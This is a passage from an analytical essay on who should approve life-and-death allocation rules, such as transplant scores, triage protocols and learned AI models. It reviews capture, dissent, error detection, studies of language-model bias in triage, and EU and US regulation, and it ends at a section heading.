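Experiments on perceived legitimacy have mostly used hypothetical cases. In nine studies published in 2018, Bigman and Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, medicine, law and war, in some of the studies even when the outcome was good. The dislike was hard to remove, though limiting the machine to advice reduced it. In a 2020 experiment with 572 people, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich compared ways of making European Union policy. Participants tended to see an algorithm deciding alone as illegitimate. When an algorithm worked with elected institutions, they rated the process and results about as highly as those of the existing system, but considered the existing system more democratic.

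In a 2019 laboratory study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Telling participants which standards of fairness the algorithm met did not make it seem fairer, and explaining the result had mixed effects. Perceived fairness improved consistently when the group could adjust the division. A transplant program could not give patients that kind of control over the waiting list, because each would have a reason to move themselves up.

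Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu reported in 2020 that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this mattered more to them than being told it was very biased against some groups. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that an appeal process made unfavourable decisions by companies' algorithms seem more legitimate, but notices and impact statements generally did not. Most of the benefit disappeared if the algorithm used race or an arbitrary factor such as the day of the week. The studies measured different things on different scales, so their effect sizes are hard to compare.

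People are more likely to accept a rule that benefits them, so acceptance is not proof of normative legitimacy. Suppose 80 per cent of the people who benefit from a rule accept it, as do 20 per cent of those it harms. Out of 100 people, 74 would then accept a rule that benefits 90 and harms 10 (72 + 2), while 50 would accept a rule that benefits 50 and harms 50 (40 + 10). The first rule looks more legitimate even if all it does is put a disabled minority last. The bias is worse in triage, because some of the people the rule harms will die before anyone can survey them.

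Acceptance can also rest on a false belief about the procedure. Patients might accept a low rank more readily if they can appeal, even if the appeal panel has never changed anyone's rank. The patients' acceptance would carry little weight unless the approving body published how many appeals succeed.

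## How the bodies compare on expertise, capture and disagreement

People sometimes accept a procedure that works badly, so an approving body's popularity is weak evidence of how well it does its job. Its record, including how it responded to objections, is better evidence.

| Case | Who decided | Who could object beforehand | What happened to dissent | What went wrong | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
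| US kidney and lung allocation scores | The network's board, under a federal agency | Organ committees; usually also the public | The board changed the lung score although its committee preferred no change | A race adjustment in kidney tests delayed Black patients' listing | Kidney specialists outside the network |
| Britain's liver score | A review committee for NHSBT, on its liver group's advice | Patient charities | NHSBT agreed to monitoring but kept the five-year cap | Cancer patients got few offers; younger patients waited longer | A charity before launch; later NHSBT's monitors, doctors and a patient |
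| US triage protocols and Germany's triage law | State health officials; the German parliament | Advisory committees; in Maryland, public forums | US complaints led to settlements; German doctors won in court | The organ-failure score overestimated Black patients' deaths; the German parliament lacked the power to legislate | Researchers; the Constitutional Court |
| The drug aducanumab | FDA officials | Outside advisers and agency statisticians | Officials used a standard on which the advisers had not voted | The drug left the market with its benefit unproven | The advisers, before approval |
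| The Boeing 737 MAX's flight software | The FAA, partly through Boeing employees | FAA and Boeing engineers | Boeing employees' doubts did not reach the FAA | One faulty sensor could lead to a crash | Investigators, after two crashes |
| Germany's crash rule and Britain's draft driving principles | The German parliament; British ministers, then Parliament | An expert commission in Germany; anyone in Britain | The German commission reported its disagreement; Britain has yet to respond to comments | No known failure | Nobody so far |
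| Autonomous weapons | Defence ministries | Military lawyers and officials | Mostly secret | Unknown | Outsiders can't tell |

A failure rate calculated from this table would be misleading, because the table includes only documented cases, and these were often documented after something had gone wrong. Suppose public bodies approve 1,000 rules and 20 fail badly. If researchers write about 15 of the failures and only five of the 980 successes, three-quarters of the published cases are failures, although the true rate is 2 per cent. Weapons have the opposite problem, because secrecy would hide failures even if they were common.

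### Technical knowledge and authority over values

One way to tell a technical question from a question of values is to ask whether perfect data would settle it. How fast airline pilots respond to a software fault is a technical question, and simulator tests could have corrected Boeing's assumption of four seconds. No study can establish how much a 30-year-old's later decades should count against a 60-year-old's next five years, so that is a question of values.

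In the British liver score, this value judgement was treated as a technical detail. According to the Liver Advisory Group's allocation policy, the working unit set up in November 2013 had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival after registration. Those instructions already settled much of the moral question, because they left out patients' ages and how long they had been ill. The developers then capped survival at five years because they lacked longer records. The cap gave every later year a value of zero, which nobody seems to have defended as a principle.

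Narayanan and colleagues observe that public explanations of the score focused on its inputs, such as age and blood results. They argue that what a formula predicts often matters more for fairness than its inputs. A lay member who read the list of 28 inputs might have objected to the use of age but would not have learned about the cap.

A post on a BMJ blog argues that allocation algorithms are useful partly because they require people to state their values and how much weight each should get. The American lung score does this fairly well, since anyone can read its five weights. But the board's resolution left out the new distance scale, which affected the ranking more than the new weight did.

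Bodies with authority over values can also overreach on technical questions. The lung board was entitled to decide how much delay in placing organs the country should tolerate. But it acted without evidence on the factual question of whether a new weight would stop staff from skipping patients.

The German doctors who argued that no statute can regulate triage made the opposite mistake by treating a question of values as one of medical expertise.

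### Testing the claims of capture

Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for anyone who claims that a special interest has captured a regulator. The claim needs:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from the public interest and towards the special interest;
- intent and action by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

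Having a motive is not enough to show capture, and neither is benefiting from the rule, because almost any regulation benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. A reviewer in The New Rambler calls the standard exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case meets it without controversy.

Another difficulty is that people can present almost any policy as serving the public interest (Engstrom 2013). This matters less when the law is as specific as the aviation rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

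Although Carpenter and Moss write mainly about industry, they allow that other groups, such as labour unions, can capture a regulator. The same standard can therefore test claims about professions and government agencies:

| Verdict | Claim | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown, for one decision | Boeing captured the FAA's decision on 737 MAX pilot training | Boeing admitted that two of its pilots deceived the FAA's training staff | Proof that the rest of the certification went the same way |
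| Plausible | Biogen captured the review of aducanumab | Officials switched to an easier standard after working closely with the company | Proof that Biogen caused the switch |
| Plausible | Volkswagen captured Germany's motor authority | A court found the authority's approval of a software fix unlawful | Proof of influence, as opposed to carelessness |
| Not shown | Carmakers captured Germany's crash rule | Two had executives on the ethics commission | Proof that they obtained the gaps in the law |
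| Not shown | Transplant doctors captured US lung policy | Some work at hospitals that gain or lose when distance counts for more | A shift in their favour, since the board went against their committee |
| Not shown | The federal agency captured the lung board | The agency pressed for quick action | Agreement that the change harmed the public |
| Not shown | Transplant professionals captured Britain's liver score | They helped design, approve and monitor it | A benefit to them from the cap |
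| Not shown | German doctors captured triage law | They went to court to regain discretion | A ruling that favoured their interests over the public's; the Court applied limits on federal power |
| Untestable | Armed forces captured weapon reviews | The ministry that wants the weapon reviews it | Published decisions |

The evidence of Boeing's intent is unusually direct. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found minutes of a June 2013 meeting where Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because they feared that calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan. One could still argue that this was not capture, because the definition requires a consistent or repeated shift and deceiving a regulator is different from winning it over.

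The House committee's evidence of wider influence is less persuasive. FAA managers overruled their specialists about lightning protection on Boeing's 787, but managers sometimes have good reasons to do that. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures are troubling, but they measure perceptions and cover only the people who answered.

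If Boeing did capture the FAA, Carpenter and Moss would call it "corrosive" capture, because it weakened a safety rule. Older theories of capture were mainly about firms that used regulation to keep out competitors. It would probably also be "weak" capture, which leaves the public better off with the regulator than without one, since most people would still rather fly in a certified aircraft than an uncertified one.

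The approval of aducanumab may be an example of what James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls cultural capture. Officials who deal constantly with a company can come to see problems as the company does, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss would still require proof that Biogen sought this influence for its own benefit. Biogen wanted approval, but officials had their own reason to grant it, because good treatments were lacking.

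Pressure from government is harder to classify, because elected officials have some right to define the public interest. The federal agency that pressed the lung board had a legitimate aim, but a board's approval means little if it cannot realistically refuse.

The British liver case looks more like a profession checking its own work than like capture. According to the Liver Advisory Group's policy, the committee that used to approve the policy ended in 2020, and a group responsible for clinical audit and risk took over. Engstrom describes a classic theory in which some interests keep winning because they have more at stake or find it easier to organize. The older patients who gained from the score do not appear to have been better organized than young patients, although young patients may seem to fit the theory because they are few and often very ill.

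### What each way of handling dissent achieved

A majority vote settles a question quickly, but later critics can learn little from it. The lung board's vote of 30 to 2 shows that two members disagreed, but not what evidence might have changed the majority's mind. A vote also covers only the question asked, so FDA officials could approve aducanumab without formally contradicting their advisers.

Decision-makers may take conditional advice and ignore the condition. For example, the lung committee preferred no change, but this appears less clearly in the board's minutes than the committee's fallback choice of distance scale. In Britain, the charity PSC Support endorsed ranking patients by benefit but objected to the cap, and NHSBT kept both. The charity had also asked for regular reviews, and NHSBT's monitoring committee later noticed how few offers cancer patients were getting. The request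 for reviews did more good than the objection to the cap, probably because monitoring produced figures that NHSBT had to explain.

Written dissent helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In 2015 a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the question stayed inside Boeing. PSC Support sent its objection to NHSBT, the body in charge, and published it, so critics could later prove that NHSBT had received a warning.

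Dissent can be hard to trace even in an official inquiry. Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet Anti-Stall* (2019) reports that the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not require its members to agree. Readers therefore can't tell which conclusions had only minority support.

Giving reasons for an override lets other people test it, though it does not make the override right. FDA officials explained why they expected plaque removal to help patients, and later trials of similar drugs gave that expectation some support. The lung board gave so few reasons that it is hard to know what evidence would count against its decision. Giving reasons can also entrench a mistake, as when an FDA reviewer felt bound by the agency's earlier override on eteplirsen.

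Courts and enforcement agencies made the firmest corrections, though on narrow points. The US civil-rights office got Alabama to withdraw its disability criteria within weeks of a complaint. Germany's Constitutional Court forced parliament to protect disabled patients. It later struck down the resulting law because the wrong legislature had passed it, which shows that a successful court challenge can remove a rule without producing a better one.

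When an American liver patient's score understates how urgently they need a transplant, their hospital can ask the National Liver Review Board for an exception, and can appeal if the board refuses. UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* describes a proposal to revise the board's guidance after feedback from this process. British patients had no such appeal against their rank. Exceptions help only the patients whose doctors ask for them, but many similar requests can also reveal a fault in the formula.

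### How errors surfaced

The time it took to correct an error ranged from days to decades:

| Error or disputed rule | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Untested change to Britain's liver scheme | NHSBT's records do not explain | Eight days |
| Reliance on one sensor in the 737 MAX | Two crashes | Two years, from approval to grounding |
| Germany's federal triage law | A court case by doctors | Nearly three years |
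| Few liver offers for British cancer patients | NHSBT's monitoring | Four and a half years |
| Five-year cap in Britain's liver score | A charity before launch, then a patient and a newspaper | More than seven years |
| Disability criteria in Alabama's triage plan | A complaint by disability organizations | Ten years |
| Race adjustment in US kidney tests | A review by kidney specialists | Decades |

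Errors were easier to catch when they had visible effects. The untested liver change altered the number of patients on the lists that staff used to make offers, and a crash leaves wreckage to investigate. But a patient who dies after years at a low rank looks much like any other patient who died waiting. The race adjustment was even harder to notice because it came from a laboratory test that the transplant network took as given.

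In several cases, somebody knew about the problem well before anyone corrected it. PSC Support had warned about both liver problems, and Alabama's criteria were public. A Boeing test pilot had experienced the danger of a slow response in a simulator in 2012. More expertise would not have been enough, because the people who saw the problem could not make the approving body respond.

Approving bodies sometimes find their own mistakes. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that "some unexpected results" appeared when its statisticians tried to update the liver score, which led them to examine the default year. But the cancer problem reached a wider medical audience only when doctors outside the organization wrote about it in *The Lancet*.

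To test a rule, outside researchers need access to it or to records of its results, as they had with the organ-failure score. Narayanan and colleagues add that people can learn how a formula treats them without understanding how it works internally, as Sarah Meredith did with an online calculator. People outside a defence ministry usually cannot test a weapon in these ways. The public learned of the faulty estimates of how many civilians Israeli strikes would endanger through journalists' interviews with soldiers and officials.

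Public pressure can also change a rule, as another recent NHSBT decision shows. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children will get much higher priority for adult donor hearts from the second week of December. They had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over and waited five times as long, and doctors and families had campaigned against this. The change may well be right, but some adults will wait longer as a result, and a campaign on their behalf would probably attract less sympathy.

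## Approving a rule that a machine has learned

NHSBT could move children up the list for donor hearts because people had written the ranking rule and could rewrite it. A rule that a model has learned from thousands of past decisions may have no readable weights. An approving body then needs something else to approve, such as the model's behaviour in tests or the choices its developers made before training it.

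### A model for hard-to-place kidneys

Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from dead donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Many were probably usable but deteriorated while staff looked for someone to accept them. Staff sometimes try to prevent this by skipping patients and placing a kidney out of sequence. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for identifying the kidneys that justify doing so.

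The system estimates the chance that a kidney will find a taker among the first 100 patients on the list. If the chance is high, the kidney stays on the list. If it is low, the system recommends placing the kidney out of sequence. The cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is:

- A kidney stays on the list although nobody near the top will take it, so it may go to waste. The researchers set this cost at 1.
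- A kidney leaves the list although somebody near the top would have taken it, so staff bypass patients unnecessarily. The researchers call this cost β.

Let p be the chance of early acceptance. The expected cost of keeping the kidney on the list is 1 − p, and the expected cost of sending it past the queue is βp. Keeping it is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ βp, which rearranges to p ≥ 1/(1 + β). For a kidney with a 60 per cent chance of early acceptance, the choice of β settles the matter:

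| β | Threshold | Cost of keeping it on the list | Cost of sending it past the queue | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Send |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Keep |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Keep |

A lower β therefore means that more kidneys bypass the queue. The researchers chose 0.5 for their main results, which treats a possibly wasted kidney as twice as bad as an unnecessary bypass. They also tried other values from 0.1 to 9. They offer no evidence that the public would choose 0.5. They suggest that studies of clinicians and procurement staff could inform the choice, but do not mention the patients whom staff would skip.

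### What the kidney system achieved

The system combines a decision tree with 80 rules extracted from a larger model, all of which people can read. One rule sends a kidney out of sequence if its quality score is in the worst tenth, even if a biopsy found little scarring. Each rule has a margin of uncertainty and counts only if the whole margin falls on one side of the two-thirds threshold, so a rule with a margin of 60 to 72 per cent would abstain. If the tree and the extracted rules both abstain or contradict each other, the system defers the kidney for individual review.

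In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the readable rules resolved 93.5 per cent of decisions and deferred the rest. Pollack and colleagues project that the system could flag up to 43.9 per cent of historically discarded kidneys, or about 3,700 of those that went unused in 2023. This is the maximum benefit, because the system does not identify who would accept a flagged kidney. The researchers also excluded donors if staff had placed their kidneys out of sequence, so the data cannot show how often such a placement saves a kidney.

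The system's recommendations matched what happened for 80 per cent of kidneys, so the figure of 93.5 per cent should not be read as accuracy. The match was 85 per cent where the tree and the extracted rules agreed, but only 58 per cent where one of them had abstained. The published error rates also imply that the system would have sent about 8,000 of the test kidneys (37 per cent) past the queue, including 2,400 that somebody near the top would have taken. A board that approved this system with β at 0.5 could be authorizing more out-of-sequence placement, which HRSA treated as an urgent problem when it reached one organ in five.

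### Where values enter

A machine learned the kidney rules, but people made value judgements in three places. One was the choice of target, the outcome the model predicts, which here was early acceptance. Early acceptance records what surgeons and patients did with a kidney, but does not measure how long it lasted. It is also an imperfect measure of waste, because about a fifth of the test kidneys that were not accepted early were accepted later. Other targets have done serious harm. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a widely used American algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted health costs as a stand-in for illness.

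The cost of each error is another value judgement, and β makes it unusually visible.

The data also reflect values, because a model trained on past decisions copies the habits behind them. Between 2016 and 2019, 72 per cent of the kidneys in the study were accepted early, compared with 58 per cent from 2023 to mid-2025. The system learned from both periods, and nobody has established which period reflects better judgement.

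To look for bad habits, the researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-6, an OpenAI model, compare 113 of the learned rules with medical literature. The agent chose the papers and devised its own criteria. It kept 62 rules, referred 43 to doctors and proposed reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with high creatinine, which can be a sign of reversible kidney injury, and recent studies suggest that such kidneys can last as well as others. These findings give surgeons a good reason to accept the kidneys, but they are a weaker reason to reverse the rules. Under one of these rules, between 16 and 53 per cent of kidneys were accepted early. If surgeons went on refusing the rest, keeping them on the list would waste them. The researchers had also told the agent to give priority to rules about creatinine, so its focus on them is unsurprising. They call the audit exploratory, and doctors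 have not yet validated it.

A lay body could judge β if somebody translated it into a question such as "How many unnecessary bypasses would you accept to avoid one probable waste of a kidney?" An answer of two corresponds to β = 0.5. The body could also judge the target, since American patients argued about much the same question when they opposed the life-years formula. The data are harder for lay members to judge. One learned rule depends partly on whether the donor's record lists California as the state. Any lay member can ask why that should matter, but finding out requires a specialist with access to the records. Once the specialist has described the habit behind the rule, lay members can help decide whether to keep the rule.

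### Language models and their unstated priorities

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can advise on triage although nobody gave them a triage rule. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found a way to infer one. They asked each model how likely an imaginary patient was to need emergency care, and asked separately what the patient should do. The probability at which a model starts recommending emergency care shows how heavily it weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit. For example, a model that treats a missed emergency as ten times as bad should recommend emergency care to anyone whose chance of needing it is above 1 in 11.

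Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. The models were very good at telling which patients were at greater risk, but their implied trade-offs varied widely and changed with how much reasoning a model did before answering. On the clearest cases, the models caught 94 to 100 per cent of emergencies and raised false alarms for 12 to 28 per cent of other patients. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that an earlier study had tested on the same cases, caught only 48 per cent, with false alarms for about 10 per cent. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of its poor result to unstated priorities. Those priorities do not explain all of it, because the service also missed emergencies that its underlying model's own estimates should have caught.

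When the researchers told GPT-5-mini in plain language that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, it caught about 50% more emergencies without more false alarms. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions closely. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their decisions when run with little or no reasoning. An approving body could therefore set the ratio itself, but it would have to test whether a particular model applies it.

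### Consistency and bias

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on whether a kidney suited a patient by height, weight and blood type. It was right 69 per cent of the time without instructions, 88 per cent when the prompt stated the criteria, and 75 per cent when the prompt added worked examples. A few lines of ordinary software would apply those criteria correctly every time.

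In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model to make 30,618 choices in October 2025. Each choice was between two patients with the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, who were competing for a resource such as a place in a home monitoring programme. The model chose the patient listed first 77 per cent of the time. With the effect of order removed, it would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise identical white one 81 per cent of the time, and a high-status professional over a service worker 31 per cent of the time. The model could not choose to draw lots, so the format probably exaggerates its leanings. It gave the same answer to identical questions 93 per cent of the time, which shows that a model can look reliable when a tester repeats a question even if its answers depend on the order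 of the patients.

Emergency triage shows a different pattern of bias. Young and Matthews took patient records from a Boston hospital, added invented first names, and swapped each patient's gender and name. The swap changed the urgency rating in 10 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1-Nano and 44 per cent for Nemotron-3-Super, with Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral-Small-3.2 in between. Nemotron's changes went in both directions almost equally, so it was more erratic than biased. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. Removing name, age and gender from the record cut Gemini's rate of changed ratings from 11.7 to 0.5 per cent and hardly reduced its agreement with hospital staff. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with hospital staff in all five models.

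### Agreement with the public and with doctors

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of nine older models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with those people had made between the same imaginary kidney patients. The models agreed with the majority when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often disagreed with it when considerations conflicted. DeepSeek's models chose the younger patient regardless of the patients' health or drinking. Most models hardly ever chose to flip a coin, though people often did. Training smaller models on people's choices made them up to 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting further choices, but they still flipped coins mostly in the wrong cases.

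A later test found almost the opposite. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models, among them GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which of two patients should get a kidney when one had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. Among people, 68 per cent gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Models with reasoning turned on did so 9 per cent of the time and usually chose at random. They judged the patient responsible for the behaviour but rated it unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis. The patients were otherwise identical, which explains part of the contrast with the older models.

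This disagreement with the public is not clearly an error, because a transplant board could reasonably refuse to rank patients by blame, whatever a survey favoured. The board should worry, however, that a hospital using one of these models would adopt a policy on blame that nobody had approved. Switching to Llama 4 Scout, another model in the test, would reverse the policy, because that model almost always chose the patient without the history.

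Models do not improve steadily from one version to the next. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compares the values behind models' clinical choices with those of doctors. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to the doctors overall than GPT-5.2 had, but it gave patients' autonomy roughly twice as much weight as GPT-5.2 had and justice less than half as much. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which covers cancer treatment, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 31 per cent lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on strict agreement with guidelines. It and GPT-5.5 also made unsafe or premature recommendations in about a fifth of cases, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the seven other models. The companies have since released successors to the newest models in all these tests, and those successors may do better or worse.

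### What there is to approve

A body could insist on readable rules, as in the kidney system, to give critics something definite to challenge. In that study, average decision costs were only 9 per cent higher than with the best unreadable model. But people can read a rule and still miss what it does to a group. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that serving the highest category of need first can widen relative gaps as resources shrink, even without discrimination inside any category.

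Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and 90 of the first group and 10 of the second are in the high-need category. With 150 places, everyone in high need gets one and a lottery settles the rest, so about 95 of the first group and 55 of the second are served. With 100 places, only those in high need are served, 90 from the first group and 10 from the second. The first group's advantage rises from less than twofold to ninefold under the same rule. A subgroup test therefore has to cover the worst shortage the body expects, as well as normal conditions.

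For a language model, the body can approve tested behaviour. It could require a stated cost ratio and limit how often the answer may change when testers swap the patient's gender, reverse the order or reword the question. The approval has to name a fixed version, because a label such as "gpt-5-chat-latest", which Gandhi and Balas used, may not always refer to the same model. The body could also approve a plan for updates in advance, as the FDA does for medical software, and the plan could require the developer to repeat the tests before each change.

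Limiting how a model is used requires less understanding of how it works. A hospital could withhold names and donor status from the model, or let it move patients up the queue for a doctor but never down. The second limit protects patients less than it seems to, because moving one patient up makes others wait longer.

The remaining option is to leave the decision to a person and treat the model as an adviser. This is the most familiar arrangement, and its safety depends on whether the person notices when the advice is wrong.

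### Whether people catch the errors

Experiments suggest that doctors often follow an AI system's advice when it is wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported the same year that advice from a deliberately biased model lowered the diagnostic accuracy of hospital clinicians by 11 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the model's advice did not significantly help.

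People are better at spotting a machine's errors when they have information of their own. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who had seen some incorrect risk scores because of a software fault. The staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. They had heard the caller's report and could look up the family's records. A reviewer who sees only a score and a short summary has little to check the score against.

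Reviewers also need time. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulates disaster triage with AI agents as the reviewers. It starts from the concern that a reviewer who lacks independence or capacity may leave bias in place and create a false sense of safety. Gandhi and Balas suggest making clinicians check the medical reasons for a recommendation before they see the model's score, but they did not test this.

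The kidney study did not test human review either. A second model, which people cannot read, stood in for the experts who would handle the deferred kidneys. The published accuracy figures imply about 4,300 wrong recommendations on the test kidneys. About 3,900 of these, or nine in ten, concerned kidneys that the readable rules had already resolved, so even perfect experts would never have had the chance to correct them. Pollack and colleagues intend people to catch such errors by reviewing the 113 rules before use, which is far less work than checking 21,574 kidneys. But even when a rule seems sensible, reviewers cannot tell from its wording how often it will be wrong, so they also need each rule's error rate.

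## Designs for a body that approves AI decision rules

Somebody has to decide who reviews a learned rule and whether the reviewers can refuse it. Proposals for an approving body follow five broad designs:

| Design | Source of authority | Knowledge | Likeliest capture | Speed | Case for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert licensing agency | A statute that delegates the power to refuse | Strong on testing | By licensed firms, through data, fees and jobs | Months to years | Aducanumab, against |
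| Legislature that sets principles, with an agency for details | Elections | Broad on values, thin on technology | Lobbying over gaps in the wording | Years, then months | Germany's crash rule, mixed |
| Stakeholder board | Seats for affected groups | Practical experience of the rule | By the best-organized members, or by the agency that funds it | Five weeks to ten years | US kidneys, for; US lungs, against |
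| Citizens' panel | Random selection from the public | Ordinary judgement, plus the briefing | By whoever writes the briefing | Months per question | NICE's Citizens Council, mixed |
| Licensed private assessors | A government licence | Strong on testing | By the clients who pay them | Probably the fastest | Boeing's delegated staff, against |

### Agencies and legislatures

In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposes a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk and set standards for them. It would keep the most dangerous ones off the market until their developers showed that they were safe and effective. "Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence" (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) develops the idea for Europe. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to prove that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The agency would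 publish the developer's justification, or a summary of it, and could apply the requirement to the largest companies first.

An agency can test a model's accuracy much better than a lay board can. Judging whether a model is "appropriate" is harder, because no test can establish whether an ambulance model should be allowed to make one group wait longer so that crews reach another group sooner. A new agency could easily leave such trade-offs unpublished, as the FDA does.

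The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* treats an AI system as a form of public policy, partly because its designers choose which errors it should tolerate. This is a reason to involve elected lawmakers, who have the best claim to make that choice. But they may avoid making it, as Germany's parliament did when it left open whether the number of victims should matter in an unavoidable crash. Involving a legislature works best if it sets a standard that an agency can check, such as a maximum increase in risk for any group.

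### Boards, panels and private assessors

A stakeholder board suits organ allocation because patients may spend years on a waiting list, long enough to learn the rule and organize. It suits ambulance dispatch less well because most people who will need an ambulance next month don't know it yet. Charities would have to represent them, and a charity for stroke patients is easier to find than one for people who fall at home.

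Random selection avoids this dependence on organized groups but can miss small groups. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, the chance that a panel of 30 includes none of its members is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55 per cent. Reserved seats would solve that problem. A binding vote would give the panel real power, but nobody could hold its members to account for a mistake after the panel disbands. An advisory vote is easy to ignore, as the NICE panel's members found. A workable compromise is an advisory vote that the approving body can reject only if it publishes its reasons.

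Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in private regulators in 2019. Governments would license the regulators, and each developer would choose and pay one. This could attract expertise that public salaries cannot, but a regulator that refuses approval too often may lose clients. Volkswagen similarly chose and paid the technical services that tested its diesel cars. A public body could reduce the problem by assigning the regulators itself and paying them from a levy.

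Private assessors also have no right to choose the values in a rule. Abiri makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. The board's procedures can make those decisions less arbitrary, but they do not justify Meta's power to make them. Assessors are therefore better suited to checking a developer's test results than to deciding what threshold the public should accept.

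### What European and American law requires

The EU's AI Act directly covers AI models for ambulance services. Its high-risk category includes AI that classifies emergency calls, sets dispatch priorities for emergency services, or triages emergency patients, according to *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the software vendor Rayvn.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies an assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency as high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision. It does not classify a program that transcribes a call on a bad line and picks out relevant keywords as high-risk, as long as the program does not evaluate or classify the call. This distinction is thin, because seeing the words "blue lips" on a screen gives a call-taker a strong hint about urgency. A vendor might avoid the high-risk rules by describing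 its product as transcription.

Developers of high-risk emergency-call systems assess their own compliance with the EU AI Act, under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. No public authority has to approve a system before it is used, so this is not prior public authorization. Triage software that makes a clinical assessment may instead count as a medical device. AI in such products is high-risk if product law requires an outside assessment, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, which reproduces the Act's original text.

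The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13 2024* explains that the developer must also register the system in an EU database, and that a public authority must assess the effects on people's rights before using it. The public entry describes the system's purpose and outlines how it works. Detailed test results go in a technical file for regulators, so a charity could learn that a model ranks emergency calls but not whose calls it delays. Malgieri and Pasquale criticized the draft Act because developers would not have to publish their justification.

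These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those that rank emergency calls;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products.

The postponement was partly due to a lack of technical standards for how developers should comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

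The amendment also makes subgroup tests easier. Developers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias. Organizations that use the systems may now do so too, so an ambulance service could check a vendor's results against its own calls.

Two US bills from 2025 would not fill the gap, because neither would have an official approve how long one group of patients may wait so that another can benefit. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of the most advanced models join a federal testing programme before release. It concerns what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act comes closer to covering decision rules, because it would make companies assess the effects of systems they use for critical decisions,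 including in health care. Companies would report to the Federal Trade Commission but would not need its approval.

### How England approves ambulance categories

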